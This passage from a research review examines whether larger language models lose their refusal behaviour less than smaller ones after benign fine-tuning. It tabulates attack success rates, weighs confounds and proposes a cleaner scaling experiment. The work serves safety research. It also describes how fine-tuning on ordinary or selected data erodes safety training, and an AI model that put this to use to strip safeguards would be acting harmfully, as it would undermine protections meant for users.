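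The effect of size also depends on the skill. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models can do, what they do by default and how well they follow required formats. It found no consistent relation between size and forgetting on most of these measures, although smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. It pooled several model families within each size group, so differences between families could have hidden a modest effect of size. Still, the clearest evidence that larger models forget less comes from predictions of ordinary text, whereas refusing is a default behavior.

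### Refusal loss within model families

Few researchers have compared refusals before and after benign fine-tuning across several sizes of one model family. The table combines two studies that did. He et al. repeated their full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al. (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA on four tasks with checkable answers. They sent each model 1,840 harmful requests and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to label the replies. The rates can be compared only within a row.

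| Family and training data | Smaller model, before → after | Larger model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 7B: 0.0% → 13.0% | 13B: 0.2% → 28.8% |
| Llama 3, school maths | 1B: 9.4% → 11.2% | 8B: 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama 3, science with reasoning | 1B: 9.4% → 10.8% | 8B: 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Llama 3, multiple-choice science | 1B: 9.4% → 10.7% | 8B: 5.1% → 6.5% |
| Llama 3, yes-or-no reading questions | 1B: 9.4% → 17.1% | 8B: 5.1% → 7.8% |
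| Qwen3, school maths | 4B: 27.0% → 8.5% | 8B: 6.8% → 7.0% |
| Qwen3, science with reasoning | 4B: 27.0% → 14.2% | 8B: 6.8% → 5.7% |
| Qwen3, multiple-choice science | 4B: 27.0% → 48.7% | 8B: 6.8% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3, yes-or-no reading questions | 4B: 27.0% → 5.2% | 8B: 6.8% → 7.1% |

The larger Llama 2 model lost more than twice as much safety as the smaller one. Its result varied a lot across five runs (a standard deviation of 8.5 points), but the 16-point gap between the averages is probably not just noise. The gap almost disappeared after fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected for their resemblance to harmful data in the 7B model's hidden states. The attack success rate was then 71.0% for the 7B model and 71.8% for the 13B model.

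The larger Llama 3 model did somewhat better, with the harmful rate rising by an average of 1.1 points in the 8B model and 3.1 points in the 1B model. Most of this difference comes from the yes-or-no questions, on which the small model also learned far more (its accuracy rose by 45 points, compared with 19 for the large one). On school maths, the two models improved by similar amounts (26 and 23 points), and their harmful rates both rose by 1.8 points. However, safety loss did not always follow the amount learned. On multiple-choice science, the small model gained 49 points of accuracy and the large one only 9, but their harmful rates rose almost equally.

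The Qwen3 results are very little help in judging the effect of model size. The 4B model gave harmful replies to over a quarter of the requests before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on three of the four tasks made it safer. The jumps in measured harmfulness after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions are probably false positives. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Qwen3-4B model trained to answer with a single letter also answered harmful requests with single letters, and Llama Guard labelled many of those replies unsafe.

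There is less evidence on larger models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that, on a harm scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.204 after fine-tuning on Dolly and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.224. The larger model therefore didn't end up safer, but these final scores don't show whether it lost more safety during fine-tuning.

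### What else changes with size

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Developers may give them different safety training, which can have a large effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, two versions of the same Llama model had different amounts of extra refusal training. Both started at an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, but after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples they were 26 points apart, a wider gap than the one between the two sizes of Llama 2. The Llama 3 comparison has a similar weakness, because its 1B model comes from a later release (3.2) than its 8B model (3.1).

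Equal starting rates don't solve the problem, because a firm refusal and a narrow one count the same toward ASR. Suppose refusal margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and average 6 in a small model and 8 in a large one. Out of 520 harmful requests, the small model would answer about 0.7 on average and the large one about 0.02, so both would look safe. If fine-tuning then lowered every margin by 4, the ASR would be 15.9% in the small model and 2.3% in the large one. The large model would seem about seven times as durable, although the margins had fallen by the same amount in both.

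The learning rate can make a larger model lose either more or less safety than a smaller one. In Qi and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ more than doubled Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate, from 16.1% to 34.2%. Larger models usually train best at lower rates, but He and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both of their Llama 2 models. The 13B model may have lost more safety because that rate was too high for it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the most accurate version of each model from several LoRA settings and epochs. This is closer to what a customer would do, but the models being compared may have had different amounts of training. Harmful rates generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, so the choice of epoch could affect the result.

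A fixed LoRA rank also restricts the update more in wider models. At rank 16, LoRA trains 0.8% as many parameters as a square weight matrix of width 4,096 contains, but only 0.4% as many for a width of 8,192. If LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning because it restricts the update, then comparing models at the same rank favours the wider one. The effect may be small, though, if refusals depend on so few directions that even a low-rank update can change them all.

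Larger models are also better at carrying out a harmful request once they comply, and many harm scores include the quality of the answer. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *TamperBench* that, after training on openly harmful data, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had a lower harm score than Qwen3-8B-Base (0.76 versus 0.84). The two models refused about equally often, and the smaller one scored lower mainly because its answers were less specific and convincing.

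The choice of judge matters most for small models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard's harmfulness labels with a second judge's counts of compliance on models fine-tuned on Alpaca. The two measures agreed better for larger models. For Llama-1B they often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. The model would therefore appear to be recovering its safety by the first measure but still losing it by the second.

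### Small models as a guide to large ones

Even if large models forget a different amount, they might forget the same things. Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026), in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, tested this by training small and large models on the same five sequences of tasks. One sequence began with safety and continued with code, creative writing and maths. For each earlier task $i$ they computed the share of its score that a model had lost by the end of a later task $j$:

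$$\phi_{i\to j} = \frac{A_i(i) - A_i(j)}{A_i(i)}.$$

Here $A_i(j)$ is the score on task $i$ after training on task $j$. The researchers then ranked these losses within each model and compared the rankings.

| Small model | Large model | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70–0.89 |
| 410M | 6.9B | 0.90 | 0.82–0.95 |
| 1.4B | 8B | 0.89 | 0.80–0.94 |

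Small and large models thus largely agreed on which tasks were fragile. The gradients of different tasks also agreed and conflicted in similar patterns in both, which would explain the match if interference causes the losses. The results of He and colleagues are consistent with this, since examples they chose with a 7B model did just as much damage to a 13B model.

A rank correlation doesn't measure how much either model forgot. If a small model lost 40%, 20% and 10% of its scores on three tasks and a large one lost 4%, 2% and 1%, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The reported correlations also combine safety with skills such as coding and summarising, so they don't establish that refusals in particular rank the same at every size. Both models were also trained on earlier tasks through replay during this test, whereas ordinary benign fine-tuning includes no replay.

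Shihab and colleagues used the agreement to build a replay controller, a small network that decides how much of each earlier task to mix into training. Every 50 steps, it takes the model's current losses on the tasks so far as input and adjusts the mixture. They trained the controller on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and then used it unchanged on Llama-3-8B. The final model had these results in the task sequence that began with safety:

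| Replay method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Random replay, 10% | 58.7% | 89.1% |
| Random replay, 30% | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| More replay for tasks whose loss is rising | 73.5% | 87.0% |
| Controller trained on the small model | 81.2% | 88.3% |
| Controller trained on Llama itself | 82.5% | 88.1% |

The controller trained on the small model did nearly as well as one trained on Llama and took about a fiftieth of the compute to train. It also increased safety replay during the creative-writing stage, when the change in style was weakening refusals. But this is weaker evidence that forgetting is similar across model sizes than it might seem, because the controller continuously received Llama's losses, rescaled to remove differences in magnitude. A simple rule that reacted to rising losses achieved much of the improvement without a small model.

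The match between sizes was poorer for medical and legal tasks because the small models knew too little about them for their losses to be informative. Shihab and colleagues add that large models may have interactions between skills that small ones lack, such as between mathematical reasoning and writing code. Refusals could pose the same problem, since a very small model may refuse because of alarming words while a larger one responds to what the request would accomplish, and one habit may be more fragile than the other.

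### A cleaner test of scale

A clean experiment would start with base models from one family, all pretrained on the same text. Researchers would train every size on the same refusal examples until the models had the same average refusal margin, as well as the same attack success rate, on a fixed set of harmful requests. They would also train each model in a harmless habit, such as adding metric conversions to old units of length, until that habit was equally firm.

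The fine-tuning stage needs two comparisons. Giving every model the same number of tokens would show what happens when a customer moves the same dataset to a larger model. Training every model to the same accuracy on the new task would show whether size protects refusals once the models have learned equally well. Both comparisons should use a learning rate suited to each model size, and should either train all the weights or increase the LoRA rank with the model's width. The main outcomes would be the refusal margin and the strength of the harmless habit, with over-refusal measured alongside them, and none of these depends on how well a model can write malware.

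If forgetting explains the safety loss, scale should protect refusals as much as it protects the harmless habit. If a model ten times as large lost half as much of the habit, it should also lose about half as much of its refusal margin. The explanation would fit just as well if neither improved with scale. It would be much less plausible if larger models kept the habit much better than small ones but lost their refusals just as easily.

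The loss-of-access account could explain such a split. In the simplified network of Palit and colleagues, if the fact-specific parts of two inputs point in random directions, their typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. This overlap falls from 0.031 to 0.016 as the width grows from 1,024 to 4,096, but the overlap that all inputs share, $\alpha$, need not change. Greater width would then reduce the slow erosion of individual skills without preventing a common shift towards compliance. Large models would still stop refusing, but one uniform correction should restore their original pattern of refusals and answers more completely than in small models.

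If the content account is right, the loss of refusals should depend mainly on the answers in the training data. Datasets that do unusual damage at one model size should do so at the others, and changing only the format of the answers should alter the loss at every size. Scale could still help if larger models separated harmless requests from harmful ones more sharply, because learning to answer harmless requests would then have less effect on how they respond to harmful ones. That benefit would be specific to refusals, so refusals would become more durable with size even if the metric conversions didn't.
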